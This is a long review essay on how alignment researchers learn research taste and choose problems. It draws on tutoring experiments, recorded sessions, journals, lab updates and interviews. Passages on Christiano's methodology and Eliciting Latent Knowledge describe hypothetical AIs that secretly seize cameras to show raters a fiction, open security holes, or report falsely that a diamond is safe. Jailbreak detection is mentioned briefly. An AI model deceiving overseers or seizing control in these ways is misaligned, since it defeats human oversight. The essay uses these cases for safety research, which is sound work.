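A model might produce rules that only describe how experts sound. To test for this, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o itself write replies in 122 new conversations, using each set of rules in turn. These replies received a third score for how human they sounded.

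Here too, the rules from conversations scored higher than the experts' own rules, by 0.246 points overall. The advantage was again clearest in caring, at 0.448 points, while the 0.170-point advantage in usefulness fell just short of statistical significance. Replies based on the conversation rules also scored 0.675 points higher than the experts' replies. But the experts had scored only about 0.04 points above GPT-4o with no rules, so this scale hardly separates an expert teacher from an unaided chatbot.

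In the first test for copying, Cho and colleagues varied the number of conversations the model saw, from one to 320. With one to three, its replies varied in quality and scored near or below the experts'. With many more, its replies consistently scored above the experts', and the scores then levelled off. Cho and colleagues argue that a model copying style would not need so many examples. This is weak evidence, because a model might also need a fair number of examples to learn a feature of style, such as the experts' habit of beginning with praise.

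The second test replaced the extracted rules with published advice. Some of it was general advice on correcting students in any subject, some was about helping students with their writing, and some was the same writing advice with mathematical words swapped in, so that "writing" became "problem-solving". The extracted rules did better than both versions of the writing advice. Their overall score did not differ significantly from that of the general advice, but they scored higher on usefulness, by 0.40 points over one set of general advice and 0.60 over the other, and 0.31 points lower on caring than one of those sets.

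This is the study's best evidence that the extracted rules contained more than advice on tone. Generic tips from the internet were enough to make GPT-4o's replies kind, but the extracted rules made them more useful. However, GPT-4o already has extensive mathematical knowledge, so the test does not show that human novices would gain as much from the rules. It also compares the rules with generic tips, not with the experts' interviews.

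The results also depended on the model. The pattern was similar when xAI's Grok 4 Fast did the scoring, and when the work on model-written replies was repeated with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. With the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the extracted rules did not improve the replies, and the experts' own rules worked better. Current models are much stronger than any of these and may infer more from the same conversations.

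### From tutoring replies to research problems

A grader can judge a tutor's reply immediately, but the results of choosing a research problem come late. The biology trial avoided this difficulty by giving every student the same problem, so it measured how well they interpret results but not how well they choose problems.

Inferring rules from behaviour also takes many examples. GPT-4o had 320 mistakes to learn from, each with an expert's reply, and did poorly when it had three or fewer. No single researcher chooses that many problems. Combining the choices of many researchers would help, but Baig and colleagues found that experienced researchers often disagree about which proposal is better, so a rule inferred from their combined choices might not describe any of them.

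A rule that fits the choices may still not help on a new problem. According to a chapter on modelling expertise from the National Academies Press, trainees who learn only which action to take in which condition usually cannot transfer the skill, because they have not learned the reasons for the actions. The tutoring experiment could not detect a failure to transfer, because it tested novices on the same type of mistake minutes after they had read the rules.

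A trial on smaller research decisions would be much easier to run. A group could teach half its newcomers a specific rule from the TasteVal transcripts, such as measuring the spread between repeated runs before believing a gain, and give the other half general advice to be careful about noise. Both halves would work on new problems that can be scored reliably, and the group would record how much computing time each person used to reach a given result. The group would have an answer within days, without relying on anyone's opinion of how the work sounded.

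The number of newcomers would still limit a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the meta-analysis average, a simple trial needs about 21 people in each group. To detect an effect the size of the one in the biology trial, it needs about 120. If the trial were about choosing problems, and disagreement among the judges halved that smaller effect, it would need about 480 in each group.

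## Recorded sessions and working notes by alignment researchers

Few newcomers can interview a senior alignment researcher or sit in on a laboratory's meetings, but anyone can study a research record, a public trace of how someone worked, such as a recorded session, a diary or working notes. Researchers usually make these records without instructions from a psychologist, and they choose which ones to publish.

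### A recorded experiment

In *Real-Time Research Recording*, Nanda (2022) published a video of himself investigating a question about transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its attention layers let each token draw information from others. Attention alone ignores the order of the earlier tokens, so developers usually add positional embeddings, which are numbers that encode each token's position. Nanda left them out and trained a small transformer to output the token just before the current one. The model seemed to lack the information it needed, because nothing in its input directly indicated which earlier token came last.

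A two-layer model learned to compute each token's position. Causal masking makes this possible because it lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the number of tokens it can draw on equals its position. The first layer could average all of these tokens. If every text begins with the same marker, the marker makes up 1/5 of the average for the fifth token and 1/50 for the fiftieth, so the model can compute the position from the marker's share. The second layer can then use the positions to find the previous token. When a reader guessed that the result depended on causal masking, Nanda agreed.

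Nanda wrote code as he talked, using a software library that he was developing and wanted to test. He had to decide how to train the model and how to turn his question into an experiment. He also spent 15 minutes debugging spikes in the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are and should fall during training.

A viewer later suggested that training failed because Nanda had written "max" instead of "min" in the code that sets the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training. Researchers often raise this rate gradually at the start and then hold it steady. To do this over 100 steps, they can multiply the full rate by min(1, t/100), where t is the step number. With "max", the rate would stay at its full value until step 100 and then grow, reaching ten times the intended value by step 1,000. This would explain why training went well at first.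 A paper would normally leave out such an episode, so its readers could not diagnose the problem.

Nanda wanted to show how long research takes, how often things go wrong and what being confused looks like. But he said he picked a small, self-contained question because it would make a good example, and that he would not have published the session if it had been too much of a mess. The video therefore shows mistakes within a project that worked, and a learner cannot use it to judge how often a strong researcher spends an afternoon without making progress.

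Another viewer pointed out a paper, unknown to Nanda, that had already found the same effect in different models and datasets. This hardly matters for a demonstration, but a learner who copied the session would not learn to check for earlier work. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda (2025) tells newcomers to check first, since AI tools have made literature searches much easier.

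### What viewers said they learned

Logan Riggs commented that five people had watched the video together, pausing it to predict what would come next, and wanted a second part. Garrett Baker described multiplying matrices from inside a network and plotting the results without any theory of how the network worked. The plots were sometimes interesting, but Baker had no idea what to do with them. After watching Nanda, Baker thought this work had lacked an explicit hypothesis that the results could support or contradict.

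Nanda replied that this was only partly right. Forming and testing hypotheses usually works well, but sometimes a researcher knows too little to form a sensible one. Nanda had not expected, for example, that a network he studied would use trigonometry to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. In such cases, he said, a researcher can apply standard tools without a hypothesis and look for one in the results, although this is harder. Baker could have watched the video many times without learning this exception, because Nanda's question already suggested what to look for.

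These comments are self-reports from people who chose to watch the video and liked it enough to reply. Nobody compared their research before and after they watched it, and the biology students' confidence poorly predicted the quality of their reports. Baker's comment is better evidence than general praise because Baker named a habit that a mentor could look for in the next project.

Baker's one criticism was that Nanda did not explain the code that Copilot, an AI coding assistant, filled in for him. This problem has probably grown. Daniel Tan, a doctoral student who works on alignment, publishes a selection of short research notes. In one from February 2025, he says that he describes an experiment to an AI system, lets it write the code and pastes in any error messages for it to fix (Tan, 2026, *Notes*). A recording of this would show few of the small coding decisions that viewers could see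 Nanda make. It would be useful only if the researcher said what they checked before trusting the result.

### Working in front of an audience

Andy Matuschak, a researcher and designer who helped build Apple's iOS, has streamed three long working sessions: one writing about a disagreement with a book, one reading a review paper, and one building a software prototype. In *Could streaming help convey tacit knowledge?*, he reports that he found it easy to concentrate for more than five hours, but could not narrate and ruminate at the same time and had to switch between them when he got stuck. Explaining his confusion sometimes cleared it up, but he thought that putting an idea into words too early could damage it.

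Matuschak also felt pressure to get unstuck sooner than usual, by giving up or changing his approach. In private, he had often solved a problem by persisting for hours or even weeks. He had a vague sense of performing too, and worried that this would make him avoid work that was difficult, strange or beyond his understanding.

This is one person's impression of three sessions, but it fits the experiments in which explaining changed how people solved problems. It also suggests that recordings will contain too little of the time researchers spend stuck, so a learner might conclude that strong researchers change direction after a few minutes. For exploratory work on small models, Nanda tells newcomers to make a new plot every few minutes if their experiments are quick, and to try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours. Matuschak's experience is a reason not to apply the same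 limit to a hard conceptual problem.

Matuschak doubted that his viewers learned much. Some told him they had, but he wondered whether they were deluding themselves and how much insight they gained per minute. He also suggested that a screen recording might be better than a live stream, because he had spent the first 20 minutes of one session explaining background that anyone who joined later would have missed.

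Both men's videos appear in *The Best Tacit Knowledge Videos on Every Subject*, a list that readers of the forum LessWrong helped to compile. It covers subjects ranging from carpentry to mathematics and includes videos of the mathematician Tim Gowers thinking through problems in real time. In the version last updated in August 2024, Nanda is the only alignment researcher in the research category.

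Contributors to the list were asked to say why each expert was credible, but the rules also asked for "quantity, not quality" and told people to share a video even if they could not explain this. One commenter warned that an investor on the list had made his money from a speculative craze, and that charlatans in finance can hide behind lucky results for a long time. Luck also affects research, so one famous result is a weak reason to copy someone's methods. The list also includes a tour of one writer's computer setup, with a note that he later changed his mind about its benefits. Without the note, viewers could adopt a habit he has dropped.

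### Research journals and short notes

In December 2022, Shoshannah Tekofsky had received a grant to study alignment but was unsure whether she was the right person for the work. In *Research Principles for 6 Months of AI Alignment Studies*, Tekofsky (2022) promised to publish her work in progress, including her confusions. She argued that memory is selective, so an account written afterwards does not capture what the research was like. A journal kept during the research does capture this, but its readers get more dead ends and no hindsight.

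In this first entry, Tekofsky explained why she would look for new approaches instead of following established ones. She estimated the chance of each outcome under both strategies:

| Outcome | Looking for new paths | Following known paths |
|---|---|---|
| Useful path that others already follow | 10% | 80% |
| Useful new path | 10% | 1% |
| Dead end that others already know about | 20% | 10% |
| New dead end | 60% | 9% |

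By these estimates, exploring made finding a useful new path ten times as likely, but reduced the chance of ending up on any useful path from 81% to 20%. Tekofsky accepted this because she also valued new dead ends, which other people could avoid if she wrote them down. She said the numbers expressed her intuitions and might be wrong.

Few researchers publish their reasons for a decision in this much detail before they know how it will turn out. Hindsight could not have affected the estimates, and a reader who disagrees can point to the number they would change. It is harder to follow what happened next, because most weeks have no entry of their own. Tekofsky, in *Research Journals*, called the series weekly notes from a six-month period, but it has only seven entries.

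Tan's notes, which run from December 2024 to June 2026, show changes of mind better. In February 2026, he wrote that he had become much more decisive about dropping projects that were not excellent. He could often tell immediately when something was excellent, and thought he continued with other projects out of inertia or fear of missing out. He made an exception for work he expected to improve, such as a first project in a new field.

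In June, he wrote that he had once been too quick to drop projects when other people said they planned to do the same thing. They might never start, or might do a less interesting version. He would also learn from doing the work himself, and a field usually has room for two attempts. A reader who saw only the February note might abandon a good project as soon as a competitor appeared.

Neither note names the projects that Tan dropped or describes how he felt about them at the time. Readers cannot check whether the feeling of excellence predicted success, or whether he was right to stop. As with the general advice in the lie detector example, they get a clear rule without the cues for applying it. An interviewer could follow up on either note by asking Tan to describe the last project he gave up.

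Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes published a review of his 2025 work and a plan for 2026. The review, which LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025) released as audio, divides the year's work into eight strands. Because the plan is dated, readers can later see which strands he kept and which he dropped, even if he has forgotten what he intended.

### Informal updates from AI laboratories

Several AI companies publish research that is too small or too early for a paper. Anthropic asks readers to treat its interpretability updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Those updates inspired a Google DeepMind series that includes replications and negative results.

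A May entry in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) begins with a puzzle about features, which are patterns in a model's activations that seem to represent concepts. Two features both appeared to represent green and were active when someone asked the model for the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. The researchers looked at which later features each one influenced. The second was connected to the codes that programmers use for colours, so they predicted that it would matter if they asked for the code for green. When they asked for that code and suppressed the second feature, the model gave the code for blue.

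They then asked an AI model to pick out the influential feature in each of ten groups of similar features. They scored its rankings from 0 (right feature first) to 1 (right feature last), so random guessing would average 0.5. The model scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it was also given the later features.

A learner can follow the reasoning from a surprise to an explanation, a risky prediction and a broader test. But every step succeeds, and the account doesn't cover failed explanations or why the team chose this puzzle over others. An entry in the June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) comes closer to mentioning dead ends. It says the team had tried workarounds for an earlier problem "with varying degrees of success", but describes only one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes a first attempt to find out why a model playing a preschool child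 says it does not know the square root of 27. That entry ends with open questions, which show learners what the researcher would look at next.

Google DeepMind's second update records a much bigger change of mind. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) had spent a lot of time on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a model's activations down into features. They wanted to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. They expected that a detector using only a few SAE features would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns, and so would handle new jailbreaks better than a standard detector that used all the activations, but it did worse.

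The team had trained the SAEs on general text, not on real conversations with the model. To check whether this made the comparison unfair, they trained the SAEs further on conversations. The SAEs improved, but the standard detector still performed better. The team also used the SAE features to find that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. This was a real case of the flaw in the invented lie detector, and the team removed these differences before the comparison. They concluded that they should do less research on SAEs and listed other topics to explore.

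The update says that the experiment alone was not enough to justify the change. In the comments, Nanda, who leads the team, listed the other reasons, including failures on several other tasks and successes that seemed contrived. He admitted that it was awkward to present the decision alongside an experiment that was only one factor in it, though a more emotionally striking one, and said that the team disagreed about how much weight to give it. A learner who read only the results might think that one negative result is enough to abandon years of work.

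Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with the interpretation. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat the standard detector, so the experiment could not show that SAEs had failed to find the model's concepts. He also thought that researchers had chosen poor applications for interpretability, and regretted leaving his views on better ones in "cranky google doc comments and slack messages". Choosing applications is the type of judgment a newcomer would want to learn.

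Papers also tend to leave out wishful thinking. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, researchers who ran similar tests say they had really wanted SAEs to win. At first they kept believing promising results, which disappeared when they looked hard for a strong alternative method to compare SAEs against. A newcomer could immediately adopt the habit of improving the simplest competing method before trusting a gain.

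### Private and public notebooks

Tan keeps each experiment's code in its own folder, labelled with the date and a short name, so he can trace any result in his slides back to its code. He also says that keeping a log helped him notice when he was stuck and needed to ask for help.

Making notes readable for others can remove information that a learner needs. Tan first drafts a paper with every experiment included, often in the order he did them, and then reorganises it around the claims he can support. The first draft is much closer to a research record, but readers normally see only the second. Even the informal Anthropic updates have editors. In *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment blog, OpenAI compares the blog to a lab notebook but also promises rigorous and clear posts, whereas a real notebook contains a lot of work that is neither.

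Researchers also select what to publish. Tan's page is a selection from notes he had already chosen to post on LessWrong. OpenAI's blog let the company publish more of its work. Bashkansky (2025) wrote in *Announcing OpenAI's alignment research blog* that the company was doing more safety research than she had expected, but that much of it was too short or informal for the main blog. Commenting on her post, a Google DeepMind researcher argued that a separate website mainly helps a company's reputation, and said that his team usually posts informal work directly on LessWrong and a related forum.

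An audience can influence the research as well as the notes. Tekofsky worried about "audience capture", in which approval gradually changes what someone does. Her example was an online performer who started with violin videos and ended up eating enormous meals because viewers rewarded it. She hoped committing to her principles in advance would protect her. Tan posted notes every day for two weeks in January 2025 instead of keeping them private, and welcomed the votes as a rough guide to what others found interesting. Matuschak enjoyed having a video to show at the end of the day, but thought this feeling was dangerous because his projects take so long that most days produce nothing to show.

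Votes on LessWrong give some idea of what readers reward. Tekofsky's review of OpenAI's alignment work has 53 points, while *Loose Threads on Intelligence* (Tekofsky, 2022) has 11. Tan's two notes about dropping projects have 9 and 15 points, compared with 81 for a note about procrastination. This is weak evidence, because votes also depend on the topic and on how many people happen to see a post, but a researcher who followed them would probably write less about their own decisions. A post with few votes can still get useful feedback. Leon Lang replied to many of the ideas in *Loose Threads on Intelligence* in turn.

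Other records are confidential. Tan suspects that AI companies have a store of alignment research that they can never publish because it would reveal how they train their models. At the *London Alignment Workshop* in 2026, everything was off the record unless a speaker or participant agreed otherwise. This probably helps people speak frankly, but outsiders cannot hear the kind of discussion that Dunbar found more informative than notebooks or papers. A newcomer to a research group could learn a lot by asking to read its old drafts, comments and messages.

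### Recording researchers to train AI

Soon after Nanda's video came out, a Google engineer proposed that alignment researchers record their work so that developers could later train AI research assistants on it. A ten-page paper may contain years of thought but show little of how the researcher got there. The engineer wanted to collect document edit histories, messages, meetings, keystrokes and screen recordings, and occasionally sessions with commentary. A model could learn from a half-finished document, for example, by predicting what its author would add or delete next.

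The engineer gave two reasons for alignment researchers to go first. Their data could speed up safety research without giving the same help to people who make AI more powerful. A model that imitates people might also be less likely to cheat than one trained to earn rewards. The first reason depends on how different the two types of research are, and the engineer conceded that much of the code is similar. A model that had learned to plan experiments from alignment researchers could probably plan other experiments too.

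Collecting the data would also take researchers' time and create risks. Nanda estimated that narrating an hour of his normal work would make it take 10–20% longer, and that choosing a suitable problem and editing the video would add more time. This is somewhat more than the 6% slowdown in Wurgaft and colleagues' number game. Recordings could leak private conversations or dangerous research, and newcomers might avoid a field where constant surveillance seemed to be expected. The engineer therefore wanted participation to be voluntary and researchers to control who could use their data.

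The engineer suggested setting up an organisation to provide recording tools and store the data, but no such organisation or public dataset seems to have followed. The closest project is probably Le's pilot, which was not designed for alignment. Baig and colleagues collected alignment researchers' scores for finished proposals, but not recordings of how people develop them. AI companies could be training models on their own staff's documents without announcing it.

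Developers may have needed the recordings less than the engineer expected. Nanda noted in 2025 that all the leading models now learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. The engineer had acknowledged that this approach would need much less data from researchers. It works best when a program can score the result, as in TasteVal. Nobody has a comparable score for choosing a research problem, so records of how people choose one would still be valuable. Some already exist in the edit histories of shared documents, which may preserve ideas a group considered and deleted before settling on a project.

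## Essays and interviews on how alignment researchers choose problems

Few recordings cover the months in which a researcher settles on a problem, so newcomers learn about these decisions mostly from essays and interviews. These are retrospective, and most give general advice instead of retracing one decision. The more useful ones describe real cases, the cues the researcher noticed, the options they rejected and what would make them change course.

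### Inventing ways for an idea to fail

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, describes an unusually explicit procedure in *My research methodology* (2021). He wants to avoid "egregiously misaligned" AI, meaning AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes a training method, looks for a plausible story in which it produces such an AI, and revises or replaces the method if he finds one.

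Christiano rejects a method if he can think of any plausible way it could fail, even an unlikely one. He admits that meeting this standard may be impossible, but sees practical advantages in trying. He can often invent a failure more quickly than he could find out how a method behaves in practice, and he can work with simple imaginary cases. A method that met the standard should also keep working however AI develops.

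In one of Christiano's examples, an AI watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos they would rate highly. In his failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan to secretly take control of the cameras and show a fiction more attractive than any real future, and it chooses this plan because the raters would like the video.

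Christiano does not know whether or when the events in this story would happen. The story is consistent with what he knows about the world, which is enough for him to look for a better method. He checks whether a story makes sense by adding details, and rejects it if they cannot fit together. For example, the AI might change some settings in a way that opens a security hole, then send a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.

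This happened with a later proposal, in which people would search for a model of the world that they could understand and that also predicted the videos. Christiano imagined an AI that predicted everything by simulating atoms, so that nothing in its model corresponded to the things people care about. He then realised that a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself, which seemed to rule out that case. But an AI could still use concepts that were simpler than atoms and alien to people, so the same difficulty returned.

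What Christiano does next depends on where he is stuck:

- If he knows no failure story for a family of methods, he looks for one that defeats the whole family.
- If he cannot find one, he makes a method more detailed, so that failures are easier to spot. A precise method that still survives is ready for experiments.
- If every method fails, he designs a new one around the known failures.
- If he has no new ideas, he examines the failure stories again, and may adopt an assumption about the world that rules some of them out.
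- If he is still stuck, he tries to combine the failures into an argument that the problem may be impossible to solve, which he would also count as success.

These rules give a good deal of guidance on when to change course, but applying them requires judging which stories are plausible. Choosing the overall problem also relies largely on tacit judgment. Christiano put the chance of finding a method that survives at 25–50%, and said the estimate came mostly from "a soup of optimistic intuitions".

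In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano knows when a failure story is convincing enough to abandon a method. His example was iterated amplification, a plan to help people supervise AI by having AI assistants break hard questions into easier ones. Critics had objected early on that this might not work for tasks such as translation if the people involved knew only one of the languages. Shah thought Christiano's later reason for looking for other methods was mostly a clearer version of this objection, and asked what had changed.

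Christiano remembered discussing the translation example in about 2016, when he still thought the plan could accommodate it. He then spent more time on applied work, and by early 2018 he believed the plan needed fundamentally new ingredients. He needed many examples to see which parts of the problem were hard. "This all feels super obvious to me now", he wrote, but it had been murky at the time.

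Shah's question worked like one from a critical decision interview, and Christiano's answer is more informative than the written rule. Christiano said he had a low bar for believing a failure story, but he kept working on a plan that had probably never been free of such stories, because he hoped to repair it. A newcomer who followed the rule literally would have given up much sooner.

### Builder and Breaker

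Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, present the same method as a game between a Builder, who proposes solutions, and a Breaker, who looks for failures. Their example is an AI that protects a diamond by operating a vault too complicated for people to follow. People approve its plans by looking at the camera footage it predicts. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake, and the AI would have to represent this somehow in order to predict the footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the AI that answers questions about what it knows. A round goes like this:

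1. The Builder proposes training the reporter on scenes so simple that people are sure of the right answers.
2. The Breaker describes a test case, in which the AI and the people both reason with networks of connected facts, but the facts in the two networks differ.
3. The Builder describes the reporter they hope to get, which translates the AI's facts into the people's facts.
4. The Breaker describes a bad reporter that would do just as well in training. It works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. The two reporters agree on every simple scene, but if there is a convincing fake, the bad one answers that the diamond is safe.
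5. The Builder can argue that the test case is implausible. If that fails, the Builder needs a new proposal.

The Builder next proposes having a person operate the vault, sometimes trying to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter that copies an ordinary observer would now make mistakes in training. The Breaker replies with a reporter that considers everything a person could have understood. It does well in training but fails when the AI uses a trick based on physics that no one knows.

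To win, the Breaker has to show that the AI understood the question, that its answer was clearly wrong, and that it knew better. A newcomer can learn from these criteria which objections count, and from the rounds how to apply them. The rounds are probably neater than the original research, since each proposal defeats exactly the previous objection.

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, alignment researcher Abram Demski sees the game as cooperative, because both players want a reliable plan and each takes responsibility for a different kind of error. A good Breaker looks for a counterexample that rules out as many similar proposals as possible. If the Breaker can find only a small technical objection, that suggests the general plan makes sense and now needs more detail.

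Demski also extends the game to probabilities. Suppose a plan works if at least one of several coins lands heads, and the Breaker objects that they might all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of all tails is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure would be catastrophic. With billions of coins, the Builder can ignore the objection.

To choose a problem, Demski suggests playing the game on all of AI alignment before settling on one part. A player who keeps getting stuck on the meaning of a word such as "agent" or "optimization" has found something worth clarifying. Playing the game on the whole problem also shows how a small project might fit into a larger plan, which the project's own results would not show.

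Alex Turner (TurnTrout) objected that the game encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a tiny, contorted set of solutions. In Turner's example, developers reward a network trained to imitate people for approaching a diamond. A Breaker might say the network could learn to pursue the reward signal instead of diamonds. Turner conjectured that the network would not yet understand its own training in detail, so early rewards would probably strengthen an interest in diamonds. Turner wanted researchers to find out which training settings make this happen, but thought Builder/Breaker arguments usually led them to dismiss simple reward training.

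Demski replied that a Builder could make this argument, or run an experiment to test it, and that players should return to rejected ideas when the alternatives look worse. Turner accepted this and said the criticism was aimed at how people seemed to play the game. They still disagreed about experiments. Demski doubted that results from today's networks would apply to much more capable ones, while Turner expected such results to narrow the uncertainty substantially.

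Christiano's low bar for rejecting a method makes the bias Turner describes likely, because a single story about how the method could fail is enough to reject it, while defending it takes much more work. Accepting that bias may be reasonable when a failure would be catastrophic and nobody could learn about it in time. A newcomer with an ordinary research question can often test the method with an experiment instead.

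### Nanda on the stages of a project and the parts of taste

Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) opens a sequence of essays based on his experience supervising more than 20 papers. He divides a project into four stages. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem, and in exploration they gather information without needing a hypothesis. In understanding, they test specific hypotheses until they are convinced, and in distillation they reduce the findings to a few claims with enough evidence to persuade a sceptic.

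Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they are still exploring but believe they should be testing a hypothesis. They have no obvious next step and feel that they are failing. His advice to make quick plots, and to change approach when researchers stop learning from them, is for this exploration stage. The distinction between stages also explains his reply to Garrett Baker about working without a hypothesis.

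The second essay, *My research process*, recommends seeking the truth, prioritising and moving fast. Speed and scepticism can conflict, and the stages help with this too, because a false lead does much less harm during exploration than in a finished paper.

Nanda then divides taste into four parts:

- Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or that an explanation is too simple.
- A conceptual framework is the technical knowledge that lets a researcher explain or overrule that feeling.
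- The strategic picture is a sense of which problems matter and what others have already tried.
- Conviction is the confidence to continue after setbacks. Nanda warns that people usually acquire it long before their intuitions are accurate.

He also tries to describe what his intuitions feel like. He gets excited when a result has unexpected structure, and wants to turn away when it is messy. When he has a beautiful hypothesis he wants to believe, he may feel that it is unstable. He then asks where that feeling comes from, works out what the possible flaw would predict, and designs an experiment to check. A learner can copy the last two steps immediately. The feelings are less useful without the results that caused them, since a newcomer may get excited by the wrong structure.

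Nanda promised an essay on choosing a problem and offered readers a draft of the whole sequence. About ten months after the first essay, the sequence had four published parts, the fourth on writing papers. The published essays therefore give the least guidance on choosing a problem, which is the decision with the slowest feedback.

Nanda credits Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as co-author of the first essay. He gave it a long voice memo and about 200,000 tokens (roughly 150,000 words) of his earlier posts. He published the text under his name, so it is good evidence of what he endorses, but weaker evidence of how he thinks. The model may have chosen some of the categories, smoothed over conflicts between posts, or added common advice that he accepted.

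To check how much of the essay reflects Nanda's own thinking, someone could ask the same model for a guide to research without giving it his material. Any advice that appeared in both would not be evidence of his thinking. The voice memo would be a better record than the essay because it would preserve his wording, hesitations and the order in which ideas came to him.

### Olah's exercises and some contrary advice

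In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah suggests that researchers ask a mentor to rate their ideas. He also suggests that they notice when someone else tries an idea they once had, and compare the result with what they expected. This can be uncomfortable, but it gives them feedback from a real outcome without having to do the project themselves. He also recommends reading the history of science and asking why some researchers pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored.

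Another exercise is to interview researchers about why they work on their problems, how they choose them and what their "big picture" is. Olah thinks a doctoral student might learn more from this than from pitching a project to a visitor with different interests. A student would probably get better answers by asking first about a real choice, such as "Which projects were you choosing between last time?", and then about the big picture.

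Olah also warns researchers against staying with a problem they took up mainly by circumstance. He suggests that every year or two they spend a week or two listing the most promising alternatives and asking which they would choose if they were starting again. People who lack hands-on knowledge of a field can first help with someone else's project, which teaches them a lot without a long commitment.

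Some of the advice Olah includes from other people contradicts learning from mentors. Sergey Gorbunov tells graduate students not to listen to established researchers, who have their own agendas, and then jokes that this advice can be used against itself. Christian Szegedy came to a similar view when looking back on a successful career. Olah replies that many students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive. This is sensible, but he gives students no way to tell which group they are in.

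Other contributors offer ways to judge an idea. Rachel Prudden imagines that another group has already published the paper and asks whether she would be excited to read it. Boaz Barak likes projects that isolate the main obstacle, even if the result will not sound impressive. Matuschak warns against starting as soon as an idea looks feasible, because he often finds a deeper version if he waits. None of them describes using the advice on a specific project.

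### Two changes of direction

In *How I select alignment research projects* (2024), Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez gives more detail because two interviewers, Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni, asked for examples. He sometimes starts from a problem and looks for a solution. At other times he tries something that seems promising and works out its importance later.

In one project, Perez wanted to test whether language models would say that they sought power or had other undesirable traits. Contractors wrote the test questions, and each round took about a week. One Friday, he told his collaborators that he would get models to write the questions over the weekend. It worked, and he soon had hundreds of tests. His other project was taking most of his time and had produced some results, but he gave it up because this one was now much more promising.

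Perez remembers being frustrated with the slow pace, but not what prompted the new idea. "I can't remember what happened", he says, only that he had a strong sense that models should be able to do the task. His account therefore lacks the cue a learner would most want. An interviewer using the critical decision method could have asked what he had seen models do that week.

Perez remembers another change better. As an intern at DeepMind, he wanted hard questions that nobody could answer, to test methods of supervising AI. He searched through questions people had typed into Google, found most of them dull, and began planning more complicated filters. A colleague suggested generating questions with a language model and sent him some excellent examples straight after their meeting. The project changed direction that week and eventually became a paper on using language models to find inputs that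 make other models misbehave. Perez still remembers his colleague's contribution, unlike the postdoc whom Dunbar interviewed.

Perez is wary of a project if each experiment takes more than a day, or if it needs a month of work before the first experiment, though he makes exceptions for unusually good ideas. He also writes a two-page plan and asks colleagues to comment, since they may point out that the project would not matter even if it succeeded. A project that makes slow progress is hard to stop because continuing always seems useful. He finds stopping easier if he has a specific alternative in mind.

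Sleight asked whether this approach works only for someone who already has good intuitions about alignment. Perez did not think his were especially strong, but said that working at Anthropic draws him towards interesting problems. Some of his taste may therefore come from his colleagues, and Perez expected the approach to work less well for junior researchers who lack a mentor.

One commenter argued that starting with whatever is quick and widely discussed leads to mediocre projects that someone else would have done anyway. Perez replied that people who dislike his research should ignore his advice. He also usefully stated the belief his advice depends on, which is that several existing research plans are promising and need more people to carry them out. If the field mainly lacks good plans, his approach is the wrong one.

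### Interviews about skill and method

Others have interviewed several researchers and tried to combine their answers. One newcomer to alignment held structured interviews with Nanda, Lauro Langosco and one other researcher, and talked less formally with several more. The newcomer wanted to know which mistakes a bright, technically able person would make without noticing them or being able to fix them quickly.

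The resulting model has three parts: taste, paranoia about one's results, and communication. Small differences in taste might matter because they compound. If a proof takes four steps and someone has an 80% chance of choosing each step correctly, they succeed 41% of the time (0.8⁴). With a 60% chance, they succeed 13% of the time (0.6⁴). In real research, people can notice a mistake and go back, so the difference should be smaller.

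The interviewer doubted that paranoia was a separate skill, since anyone can list other explanations for a result. The researchers mostly agreed that people learn it quickly, often after one round of peer review. Paranoia stayed in the model because people still underestimate how many things can go wrong. The write-up includes no incidents from the interviews. The interviewer also waited six months before finishing it and did research under a mentor in the meantime, so readers cannot separate the experts' views from the interviewer's.

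Shimi (2022), in *Methodological Therapy*, reports interviews with a handful of alignment researchers, including Demski, Steven Byrnes and John Wentworth. Shimi led a small team at the AI company Conjecture that studied how people produce knowledge. The team asked the researchers what was holding them back and how they spent their time. The most common difficulty was running experiments, followed by turning intuitions into mathematics, combining separate insights and proving theorems.

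Shimi responded by asking whether the researchers needed to do these things at all. A "cached methodology" is a way of working that someone has used for so long that they no longer notice it is a choice. For example, a researcher may assume they must prove a statement to find out whether it is true. Computer scientists have no proof that some problems are much harder to solve than to check, but they have gathered a lot of evidence for it by connecting the question to many others.

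The "therapy" would first identify what a researcher wants to achieve and which habits they are following. The team would then look for other methods scientists have used for the same purpose. It would also ask what each habit is good for and how changing it could do harm. One reader objected that Shimi's historical examples showed scientists skipping one of the four activities while still relying on others. Shimi agreed that the activities are often valuable, and said the mistake is to think that research always requires any particular one.

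In *No one size fit all epistemic strategy*, Shimi argues that physicists succeeded partly because their problems were unusually easy to study, and that researchers still lack good descriptions of which methods suit which circumstances. Such descriptions would be very useful to newcomers, but the interviews only began to provide them. *Methodological Therapy* does not report any individual researcher's answers or follow anyone through a change of method.

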